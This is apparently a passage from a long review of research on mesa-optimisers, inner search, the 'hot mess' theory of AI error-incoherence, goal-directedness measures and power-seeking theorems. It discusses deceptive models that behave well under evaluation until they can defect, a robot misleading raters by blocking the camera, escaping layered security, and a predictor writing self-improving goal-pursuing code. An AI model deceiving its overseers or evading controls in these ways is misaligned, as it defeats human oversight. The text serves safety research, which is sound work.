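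### The cost of searching

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) disputes the compression argument. Gradient descent is the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps. Vendrov says that human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Taken to an extreme, that preference leads to bogosort, which is probably one of the shortest possible sorting programs but is absurdly slow, because it shuffles a list until it happens to be in order.

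With gradient descent, by contrast, the developer fixes the size of the network in advance, for instance at 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Training then looks for the parameters that perform best within these limits. A network that considers many options and discards most of them uses computation that it could have used to choose well the first time by following good rules. Vendrov concludes that networks are much less likely to learn search than people commonly believe.

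His conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. By "search" he means evaluating many candidates and returning the best. He does not rule out a system that steers towards a represented outcome without comparing candidates, as a thermostat steers towards a set temperature. He also expects search in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

John Wentworth (2022) replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that efficient searchers do not try every option. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store, for example, finds a free hour in the calendar, picks a shop near wherever they will be, and remembers that the frozen food has to go straight home. Wentworth uses "search" to mean any process that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan for achieving it.

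Such a process can also produce its own rules of thumb. To solve a maze, it can start by ignoring the walls. The shortest route is then a straight line, so it can use straight-line distance to decide where to explore. The same rule works for many destinations. Large problems also break into smaller ones that the same search can solve, so one reusable procedure could replace many specialised ones. Wentworth expects training to favour the reusable procedure for that reason.

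Vendrov accepted much of this, and said the post had moved him substantially towards expecting efficient search algorithms inside networks, despite the resources they require. But he thought the point about reusing a procedure applied only to networks that can pass results back to themselves. He also still rejected the compression argument, because in his view training favours parameters that are small in total size, which need not mean a short program. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, had some mathematical hints that the two may be closely related, so this part of the dispute remained open.

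*Searching for Search* (Conjecture, 2022) describes why search is difficult for transformers, the networks behind large language models. A transformer makes each prediction in a fixed number of layers, and no layer can pass information back to itself. If a search evaluates options repeatedly, training has to build a separate evaluator in each place the network uses one. These limits apply to each fragment of text the model predicts. They are less severe for recent language models than for those of 2022, because a model that writes out its reasoning can read what it has written and spread a search over thousands of predictions.

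People also disagree about how far rules can go without search. The paper used chess as an example of a game that seems to need search. A commenter on the forum version replied that, with enough computing power, a very large collection of rules could play chess well, and that rules alone might reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. One of the paper's authors believed that AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a trained network with a search written by its programmers, would play at about International Master level without that search, which is very strong but not superhuman.

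Another participant invented a game in which rules of thumb seem useless. Two players take turns adding either "A" or "B" to a string, and after each turn a scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the string with one that looks random. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides the winner. Players have to compute the consequences of each letter because no known rule of thumb identifies the better one. The defender of rules agreed, and said that the claim covered only "realistic" tasks, a category they could not yet define. The computation that search requires may therefore delay its appearance or limit its use, but it does not guarantee that capable systems will never search.

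### The argument that a system without search is safer

The argument is most useful as three separate premises about a system that only follows rules of thumb, because experiments could support one and refute another:

1. It represents no goal, so it has no wrong goal to pursue.
2. In new situations its rules break down, where a searcher would find a way round.
3. It cannot work out that deceiving its trainers would serve its goal.

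If all three hold, the system's failures should mostly be capability misgeneralisation, and good behaviour in tests should be better evidence of good behaviour later. The system would be safer, but it could still do damage when it breaks down.

Researchers could test the claim about represented goals by looking inside a network for an objective and changing it. If the network then pursued the new objective skilfully in many situations, the claim would be false for that network. Even where the claim is true, a system without an internal goal can show goal misgeneralisation for as long as its rules keep working. The rule-following corner-seeker represents no goal, but "reach the corner" still predicts what it will do on an empty grid. Hubinger likewise thought that OpenAI Five had a clear behavioural objective, winning the game, without a coherent internal one.

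Much therefore depends on whether the rules do break down. Researchers could test this by putting agents with and without search behind unfamiliar obstacles and counting how often each still reaches the proxy goal. A commenter on the forum post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* illustrates why this matters for safety by comparing three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans an escape. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on his escape for one. The prison has five layers of security, each 90 per cent reliable. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail at once, which has a probability of one in 100,000, whereas Alice and Bob can arrange for them to fail together.

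In the same way, search would turn a set of unlikely, separate failures into a plan. Vendrov suspects, with some hesitation, that at a given level of ability, systems that search are more likely to misgeneralise catastrophically than systems that merely steer, though both could be lethal at high enough levels. But a system like Bob, which follows rules nearly all the time and searches occasionally, is still dangerous, so showing that rules explain most of a system's behaviour does not show that it is safe.

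The contrast between systems that break down at an obstacle and systems that find a way round it can also be overstated. As another commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* noted, search copes with new conditions only if the system knows its options, their results and how much those results are worth. A system with enough rules, meanwhile, may have one for almost any obstacle it meets. How often each kind of system fails therefore has to be measured, because it does not follow from the definition of an optimiser.

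The premise about deception is the most persuasive of the three. The agent on the three-by-three grid goes to A because it has compared the results of two plans, and a system that never compares plans cannot arrive at its strategy that way. Researchers could test for such reasoning by changing what a system is told about when training will end and seeing whether its behaviour changes to best serve its goal. They would also have to check that training had not simply rewarded the same response.

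However, a system can mislead people without reasoning about them. The robot that held its claw between the camera and the ball fooled its raters because training had rewarded the movement. It could not wait until its trainers had stopped watching to use a trick that had never earned a reward. The premise therefore gives some protection against planned betrayal, but none against misleading habits that raters reward by mistake.

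### What the 2019 paper says about systems that do not search

Hubinger and colleagues claim less than this argument does. They write that if developers could prevent learned optimisers from arising, they might not need to solve the inner alignment problem, and an imperfect training objective might be safe in more cases. They reason that a system that is not an optimiser "might not optimize the objective to such an extreme" that the results stop being good. This hope is mainly about reward misspecification, and it does not mean that such a system would learn the intended goal.

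"Risks from Learned Optimization" expects an optimiser to pursue its learned objective more reliably under distribution shift, because it computes its actions from that objective, but does not claim that only optimisers can be dangerous. A footnote says that the ultimate worry is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. The paper assumes that search is sufficient and calls for more work on that assumption. It describes itself as speculative and states that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous learned optimisers.

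Hubinger said in 2021 that the category may not cover every model of concern. One of the co-authors, commenting under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, went further, writing that the paper could have benefited from a broader view. The co-author was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, but wanted to keep the claim that a trained system's own goals generally differ from the reward that shaped it. The second claim is not about search, so if it is right, a system shown not to search could still have an unintended goal.

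## The view that capable systems will fail inconsistently

The writers discussed so far expect the worst failures of capable AI to be consistent, with a system working skilfully towards the wrong goal. In a blog post, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that their behaviour is harder to explain as the pursuit of a single fixed goal. He called this the "hot mess theory". If it holds for AI, the failures of advanced systems will mostly resemble industrial accidents, and a planned takeover by an AI system becomes less likely.

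### The hot mess theory

According to Sohl-Dickstein, arguments about misaligned superintelligence depend on the assumption that a machine smarter than people will also be "supercoherent", meaning far more consistent in its aims than any person or institution. He doubts this because humans, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. He also observes that misbehaving language models almost never pursue a clear alternative goal. Their mistakes are ill-conceived and depend on small details, such as the wording of the prompt.

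To test the theory, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. On average, the raters judged the more intelligent creatures, institutions and models to be less coherent.

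This is evidence about opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein described it as a pilot study. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. He suggested that intelligent creatures might only seem incoherent because people understand fewer of their reasons. Commenters in the forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* offered other explanations. For example, a thermostat seems coherent because it does only one thing, though it would be useless outside the conditions it was built for. The institutions may also be on the list because they are well known. If an institution needs either intelligence or coherence to become well known, few on the list will lack both, and the two qualities will seem to trade off even if they are unrelated.

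The more serious objection is that an agent can do great harm without being coherent. The commenter gwern made this point with a parody in which amoebas conclude that humans are too incoherent to threaten them. An amoeba may well be more coherent than a person, but people kill amoebas, usually without noticing, when they pour bleach down a drain.

Sohl-Dickstein had already conceded part of this, writing that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share that it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent share falls from 80 to 40 per cent, effective capability still rises from 8 to 40. The theory is therefore reassuring only if coherence falls faster than capability rises, and a ranking cannot show that. Another commenter argued that developers select for effective capability, because an incoherent system will do worse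 in training and in the market.

### Why a language model might not act as an optimiser

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) replaced the opinions with measurements. The team included Sohl-Dickstein, by then at the AI company Anthropic. The team also gave a theoretical reason to expect inconsistent failures: language models are by nature dynamical systems, not optimisers.

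A dynamical system is anything whose state changes step by step according to a rule. For a language model, the state includes the text so far, and each step adds another fragment. In this argument, a system acts as an optimiser if its steps reliably lead towards the best value of one fixed objective. It need not search internally, as an optimiser in the strict sense does. A model that has only learned to predict text can continue it in countless directions, and nothing makes them all lead to the same outcome. Developers have to train the model both to act as an optimiser and to aim at what they intend. Hägele and colleagues ask which of these two properties will be more robust.

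Proponents of this view point out that systems that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. A system picked at random would have no chance of being such an optimiser, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly one half. More capable models have more possible states and actions, which makes it harder to constrain them to optimise a fixed objective.

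The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic, and language models do both because training does not pick systems at random. One of the paper's authors agreed about grammar and said this was the point, since every useful property takes hard work to instil. But then the argument gives no reason to think that consistent pursuit of a goal is harder to instil than grammar, and AI companies are working hard on agents that can complete long tasks. The author answered that this work reduces the total number of errors but does not particularly push the mix of remaining errors in any direction. Only measurement can show what that mix is.

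A second, more specific argument in the paper is that small random errors accumulate over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects them, and that an agent often cannot undo what it has done in the real world.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues give one model the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that varies from one attempt to the next:

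error-incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent part.

The arithmetic is simplest for programming tasks, where automatic checks called unit tests either pass or fail. Suppose an agent's code passes a test in a share p of its attempts. The error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence, the share of the error that is variance, is therefore p, the pass rate for that test. An agent that passes in 6 attempts out of 30 has an error of 0.80, of which 0.16 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.2. An agent that passes in 24 out of 30 has the same variance but an error of only 0.20, so its error-incoherence is 0.8.

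A low error can therefore go with a high score for incoherence, as in this comparison of two imaginary models:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

Model B is three times as "incoherent" as model A, but it has a thirtieth of model A's consistent error and less than a third of its inconsistent error.

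### Longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors

The team tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks came from GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and a set of safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The team collected at least 30 attempts at each task. In the main science tests, the leading models could express doubt by giving a probability for each option.

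The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning for all the models and kinds of task. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how much the models wrote before answering or, in the programming tasks, by how many actions they took. In one of the most extreme cases, a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. When the team removed the answer options from the safety questions, they no longer had a fixed target from which to measure bias, but the replies generally still varied more when the models reasoned for longer.

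Difficulty is an alternative explanation, because models reason for longer about harder questions. A commenter on the critical forum post called the result trivial, arguing that harder tasks produce more slips but that there is no reason to expect them to make a wrong goal more influential. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by splitting the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar. The same happened in SWE-bench when they split the attempts by number of actions.

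This shows that differences in difficulty between questions are not the whole explanation, but it does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A long argument may simply be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model is reasoning. Raising the models' reasoning budgets, the setting that controls how much they may think, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, which also counts against a simple causal explanation. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong, rather than the cause.

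Averaging answers can also reduce inconsistent errors, but not consistent ones. When the team averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging three answers from model B would cut its variance from 0.03 to 0.01 and halve its total error. This method works for answering questions, but not for irreversible actions such as deleting a database.

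### The mixed evidence on model size

The 2023 theory was about intelligence, and the evidence about that is much less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on groups of MMLU questions. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions. Error-incoherence tended to rise with size on the hardest questions, but the trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest questions. According to the critical post, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five MMLU groups.

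The team found a clearer rise in an artificial task. They wrote a program that takes short downhill steps to the minimum of a function, then trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict its next step. Each network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, guided only by its own predictions. Larger networks had much less bias than smaller ones but only somewhat less variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective before they could follow it reliably over a long sequence.

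This experiment is a limited test of whether models acquire wrong goals. The training data contained only one objective, so the networks had no competing goal to learn. They always took the same path from a given starting point, so "variance" here means the spread across starting points, not across repeated attempts. According to the critical post, the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a different goal. A commenter who defended the paper saw the experiment as some evidence that models learn the right target first, but was unsure how strong that evidence was.

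The most damaging criticism concerns the measure itself. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the original data on model size. For these tests the models chose a single letter, and the formula then takes an "average" answer that is almost identical to the most common one. If the most common answer is right, the bias is close to zero and nearly all the error counts as variance, however rare it is. They ran the original team's code on invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options:

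| Answers to one question | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| 8 right, 1 wrong | 1.000 |
| 1 right, 8 giving the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
| 3 for each option | 0.940 |

A model that is nearly always right thus scores as more incoherent than one that answers at random.

Over a whole test, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to each of ten questions and gets ten others right 80 per cent of the time. In an average run, it departs from its usual answer twice and is wrong 12 times, so its error-incoherence is about 0.17. A larger model always gets nine of the first ten questions right, still gives the same wrong answer to the tenth, and gets the other ten right 90 per cent of the time. It departs from its usual answer once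 and is wrong twice, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. The larger model is more consistent, but its error-incoherence is three times as high.

Graham and colleagues then applied four better-known measures to the same data, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Larger models therefore answered more consistently overall, even where inconsistency made up a larger share of their remaining error. This result removes most of the support that the language model tests gave to the 2023 theory.

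The flaw less easily explains the result on reasoning length. Accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, which should tend to lower error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rises.

### Does inconsistency make a system safer?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They do not call such a system safe. They think the finding should lead researchers to worry relatively more about faulty rewards. Bias can also come from reward misspecification, which they believe was not a serious problem in their tasks. Where the reward is faulty, they fear that more capable models will make fewer errors of every other kind, so that most of the remaining error will come from the reward.

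Critics dispute the inference from how much of a model's error is variance to what kind of danger it poses. The critical forum post gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of this model's error is variance, but according to the post, that is no reason to conclude that it would not pursue goals contrary to people's interests. One of the paper's authors replied that having such a model would be a much better position to be in, because any unwanted goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time.

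That reply is reasonable if researchers measured the bias in situations where a wrong goal would affect the answer. A multiple-choice science question gives a model with an unwanted goal little chance to act on it. A deceptive model of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described would also answer safety questions as its trainers wished, so researchers would measure only its ordinary mistakes. The author correctly pointed out that deception counts as bias under the definition, since a deceptive system consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. But that bias would show up only once the system stopped pretending.

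Bias is also a poor sign of a wrong goal, because a system can fail consistently from lack of ability. On the five-by-five grid, the memoriser stuck at the wall and the corner-seeker when the coin has moved both make errors that are pure bias. Error-incoherence therefore cannot distinguish capability misgeneralisation from goal misgeneralisation. Variance also does not always mean confusion. As another commenter noted, the best strategy in many games, such as rock-paper-scissors, is to vary one's moves at random.

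The commenter who defended the paper gave the best reason to think its results matter. If a system has strong general skills and a wrong goal, it should usually know which action best serves that goal and take it every time. Video-game agents that run past a coin to the end of the level fail consistently in this way. A system that picked a new goal at random on each attempt would keep undoing its own work, which seems unlikely for a system with strong skills. A finding that errors are mostly inconsistent is therefore weak evidence against the view of Yudkowsky and Soares that skills carry over further than the intended goal. It is weak because none of these tests came near the "sharp left turn", the point at which Soares expects the trouble to begin.

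Some of the dispute was about the word "incoherence", which appeared in the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the conference listing and which many readers took to mean general confusion. Under the critical post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the term had misled people and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

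### Evidence from newer models

The models in the 2026 paper date from 2025 or earlier. Graham and colleagues also tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the more recent GPT-5.4, Opus 5 and Fable 5. They first noted that a perfectly coherent model might vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model does not care which answer it gives. Their example of indifference is a test in which models had to choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

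They therefore wrote 175 clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to each model 20 times, and another language model sorted the replies into incompatible positions. The 16 models' replies averaged 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means no contradictions. Depending on the model, between 71 and 94 per cent of the questions produced a single position.

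The models that did contradict themselves were ones that researchers had trained on narrow, harmful material to study misalignment. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave about 2.4 positions per question. Mixing harmless examples into the training data of two other such models restored their consistency, although Graham and colleagues ran only a few trials. In these cases the inconsistency came from this kind of training, not from greater intelligence.

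These results do not contradict the finding on long reasoning. The questions were short, most of the models that can reason before answering had that ability switched off, and Graham and colleagues warn that a good score does not prove a model coherent. Agents that carry out longer tasks still look unreliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. They measured reliability by combining consistency, robustness to small changes and ability to predict failure, and found that it improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even though accuracy rose. Their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. It is highest when an agent always succeeds or always fails, and an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.64, so the score does not penalise near-perfect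 models the way error-incoherence does. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent that has completed a task once may fail when it tries again. It attributes this to chance, ambiguous instructions and changes in how the agent approaches the task.

Research on what models prefer bears more directly on goals, and its results conflict. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models contradicted themselves less, the opposite of what the hot mess theory predicts. The largest models showed circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) less than 1 per cent of the time. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) set a stricter test by improving one of the options in small steps. A model with coherent values should choose that option more often at each step, but the models frequently did not, and whether a model reasoned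 before answering seemed to matter more than its size. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking of outcomes predicted 94 per cent of the choices that seven recent models made between new pairs. But these preferences did not predict how the models behaved when they had work to do, so consistent answers about goals are not good evidence that a model consistently pursues them.

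*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes three reasons an agent might fail: it loses track of an instruction during a long task, it doesn't check something before acting, or it understands the situation but has the wrong values. The post proposes rerunning recorded failures with the relevant instruction repeated just before the harmful step. If that didn't help, researchers would give the agent a way to ask for more information. Failures that persisted after both changes would point to the agent's values. The post predicts that lost instructions will account for most of the inconsistency in long tasks, but it reports no results. If the prediction is right, better memory would make agents more consistent without changing their goals, so they could pursue any wrong goals more easily.

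## The view that a system need not be an optimiser to be dangerous

Some people argue that a system can do skilled harm without being an optimiser in the strict sense, which requires an internal search and an explicit objective. They are replying to people who find it reassuring that training may well produce systems that do not search, and that the hot mess theory predicts capable systems will seldom pursue one fixed objective. There are several separate arguments that such systems can still do skilled harm, some much stronger than others.

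### Whether humans meet the definition

Matthew Barnett's forum post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* argues that humans mostly fail the strict definition of a mesa-optimiser. A person making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so habit and intuition have ruled out most options before any comparison begins. Barnett also doubts that anyone could extract a consistent objective from a human brain. Yet humans are dangerous, so he concludes that a system can be dangerous without meeting the definition.

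A commenter answered that the 9/11 attackers must have searched for a plan that served their aim, and asked for examples of highly dangerous people who had not done this. Barnett accepted that such deliberation might count as search, but he had in mind more typical behaviour, such as walking around, looking for food and working at a job. This concession weakens his argument, because the worst things people do to each other usually involve some planning.

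The two also disagreed about the word "explicit". The commenter thought that an objective stored in the connections of a brain should count as represented, but Barnett counted only objectives that someone could easily extract. Humans are optimisers some of the time on the commenter's reading but hardly ever on Barnett's, so on his reading the definition leaves out the planning that makes them dangerous. That is a good reason to change the definition, but it is not an example of a system doing great harm without planning. The commenter asked for a realistic example involving AI, and Barnett admitted that he had not argued the point adequately. He gave himself a 50 per cent chance of later writing a post with detailed examples.

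### Goals read off behaviour

Barnett preferred the term "malign generalisation", in which a system trained for one thing does another after its release, with results so bad that its designers would rather it had failed completely. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah, later lead author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, placed the main risk between this broad idea and the strict definition. He worried about systems that can sensibly be described as pursuing a goal other than the one their trainers rewarded. The risk, as he put it, is that "the AI system's capabilities might generalize without its objective generalizing". His argument applies whether or not such a system contains a search algorithm.

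Shah infers a system's objective from its behaviour, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance: we may treat a system as having goals if that helps us predict it. This affects which safety methods are worth developing. A tool that finds the objective inside a network and checks it would not help with Barnett's example, a simple network that gathers keys by following walls and heading for any key in view. Another commenter tentatively thought that all the most worrying models would search internally, at least as much as humans do. If so, researchers might be able to separate a model into parts and inspect its objective.

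Shah's argument is the hardest of these to dispute, because it requires only that a system's skills carry over to new situations while its goal does not. However, it leaves open how often skills carry over in systems that do not search. It also needs a way to infer goals from behaviour without attributing them to everything, since even a stone could be described as trying to lie still.

### Measuring goal-directedness by degree

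MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

In their example, a piece of cheese is to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. They imagine a range of mice that want the cheese, from hopeless to perfectly reliable, and choose the one whose behaviour best matches the real mouse. This one also succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the real mouse's moves, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

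(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since it is unlikely to do that by accident. The score does not depend on how the mouse decides, so a mouse that follows a fixed rule gets the same score as one that plans.

Researchers have to score a system on its effects rather than its actions, because otherwise any system that always does the same thing in the same situation would count as perfectly goal-directed. A low score may mean only that they measured the wrong effect. The main limit is that the score depends on the situations observed. In training on the five-by-five grid, the corner-seeker would score equally well for "reach the coin" and "reach the corner". MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the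 conditions could reveal which goal still predicts behaviour, but they leave this to future work. They also note that their method may be impractical for large problems. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a simpler test that checks whether a policy is nearly optimal for many reward functions that give rewards in only a few situations.

A clumsy agent can score badly on such measures however hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's result with what it could have achieved:

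goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, that the model could reach 17 cm if it measured as well as it can, and that its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is then 0.75, because it gains 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random. The team worked out what a model could do by testing it separately on each part of the task, such as estimating the height of one block.

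Most of the eight models, which dated from early 2025 or before, did not use their full abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a lasting property of a model. Urging one of them to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

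These scores concern the goal stated in the prompt, so a low score does not rule out strong pursuit of another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measurement.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour, because behaviour can be misleading if the agent is deceptive or lacks ability. The agent, the open language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a target square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the target every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of the runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the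 key.

Arghal and colleagues then trained small programs to read the agent's beliefs from its network's activity. They found a rough map of the grid that included the agent's own position and the target, and the agent's moves broadly agreed with that map. Some moves that seem to ignore the target may therefore come from a mistaken belief about where it is. Together, these studies suggest that asking whether a system is an optimiser is too crude, because a system can pursue a goal weakly or strongly. None of them measures how dangerous a given score is.

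### Steering without comparing options

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* divides optimisation into two kinds. In selection, a process can try many options, learn how good each is and keep the best. Training a neural network is selection among parameter settings. In control, a system acts in the world and gets only one attempt. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which keeps correcting its course towards the target. The strict definition of an optimiser covers selection but not control.

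Demski arranges some examples by how much they resemble agents. A bottle cap neither senses nor moves anything. A thermostat measures the temperature and corrects it. Plants resemble very complex thermostats, and achieve complicated results without any obvious target stored inside them. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world, but it probably calculates its course from formulas rather than by comparing alternatives. A chess program is a controller with selection inside it, because it examines many moves before making one. He thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before the chess program in this order.

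A system without search can cope with some new conditions through control. If a gust of wind blew the rule-following corner-seeker to another square of the empty grid, it would set off again for the corner. But feedback only deals with disturbances that the system can sense and correct. A thermostat turns up the heating when someone opens a window, but it can't warm the room if the heater breaks. Demski observes that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it, so the most capable controllers may be optimisers.

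His conclusion about danger is more limited than this section's title. He says a controller might produce "severe misalignment, but not through explicitly planned treacherous turns". In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well until it can safely misbehave. He adds that nobody understands learned optimisers well enough to be confident of this conclusion.

### Rules of thumb that approximate search

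The forum post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that trained networks will contain a messy mixture of rules of thumb and fragments of search. It compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to work through many variations and relies on intuition shaped by years of play, including long calculations. If so, there is no sharp line between optimisers and other systems. GPT-2 would fit the definition of an optimiser a little, GPT-3 a little more, and GPT-4 more again.

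Hubinger and colleagues cited Go, chess and shogi as games where rules of thumb alone do not scale, since the best programs add a search that programmers wrote. According to the post, however, AlphaGo Zero still plays Go very well with its search removed, with a rating of 3,055. The network may have rules that approximate search, or it may simulate some moves internally, and the rating does not show which.

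The post also makes testable predictions. One is that a network trained on the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit) will use rules of thumb rather than rediscover the step-by-step method taught in textbooks. A commenter expected the opposite for networks with enough layers to carry out the steps, and a co-author of the post said that such a result would change their view quite a bit. Another commenter cited experiments in which transformers learned from examples in their input about as well as a small network did after 5,000 steps of ordinary training, and took these as evidence that the transformers run something close to a real optimisation procedure.

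If the grandmaster comparison is right, sorting systems into optimisers and non-optimisers would be a poor safety test, because a system could fall partway between the two. Planning would still matter to how dangerous a system is. The post argues that long-term planning adds more to the risk of catastrophe than any other ability, and that a model without it would probably fail to take control.

### A predictor that writes an optimiser

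The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a fictional language model with almost no agent-like traits. It has no wants and no memory, and it cannot sustain more than about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. When its user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, it suggests buying them online. The user then asks for a better way, and the model writes a short program that would prompt it for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

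The model writes the program because it has learned to give good answers, not because it has paperclips as a goal. But the program has a stated goal and tries different ways of reaching it. In the essay's scenario, if the user ran the program, some of the code might detect that the many copies of the model were badly coordinated and write new programs to organise them. Eventually, a large system would be improving itself and pursuing paperclips, although the model itself had not changed.

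This is a thought experiment, and its later steps require a very capable model and a lot of luck. In what the essay presents as the true ending, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. A predictor without goals would not try to change the user's mind, which is an advantage over an agent with the goal of getting its code run. The user's decision is no longer a safeguard if the developers let the model run its own code.

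The story is a good objection to the claim that a model is safe because it does not search. By the time things go badly wrong, the programs around the model are searching, by generating options and keeping the ones that work. The story therefore shows that safety researchers have to examine the whole system, including any programs the model writes and starts, but not that the worst harms can happen without any search.

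### Decision-makers that can be retargeted

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a theorem that applies to many ways of making decisions, including some that involve no search. Its first example is the video game *Pac-Man*. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can finish at a cherry or an apple. Suppose he always chooses the outcome with the highest value, and the three outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, two make death the best outcome and four make one of the fruits best.

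The theorem generalises this count. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, and gives each outcome a probability. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is "retargetable" n times over from A to B if, for every setting that makes A more likely than B, there are n ways to rearrange the setting that meet three conditions:

- Each rearrangement makes B more likely than A.
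- Each rearranged setting is one that the procedure allows.
- Different rearrangements never lead to the same setting, even if they start from different ones.

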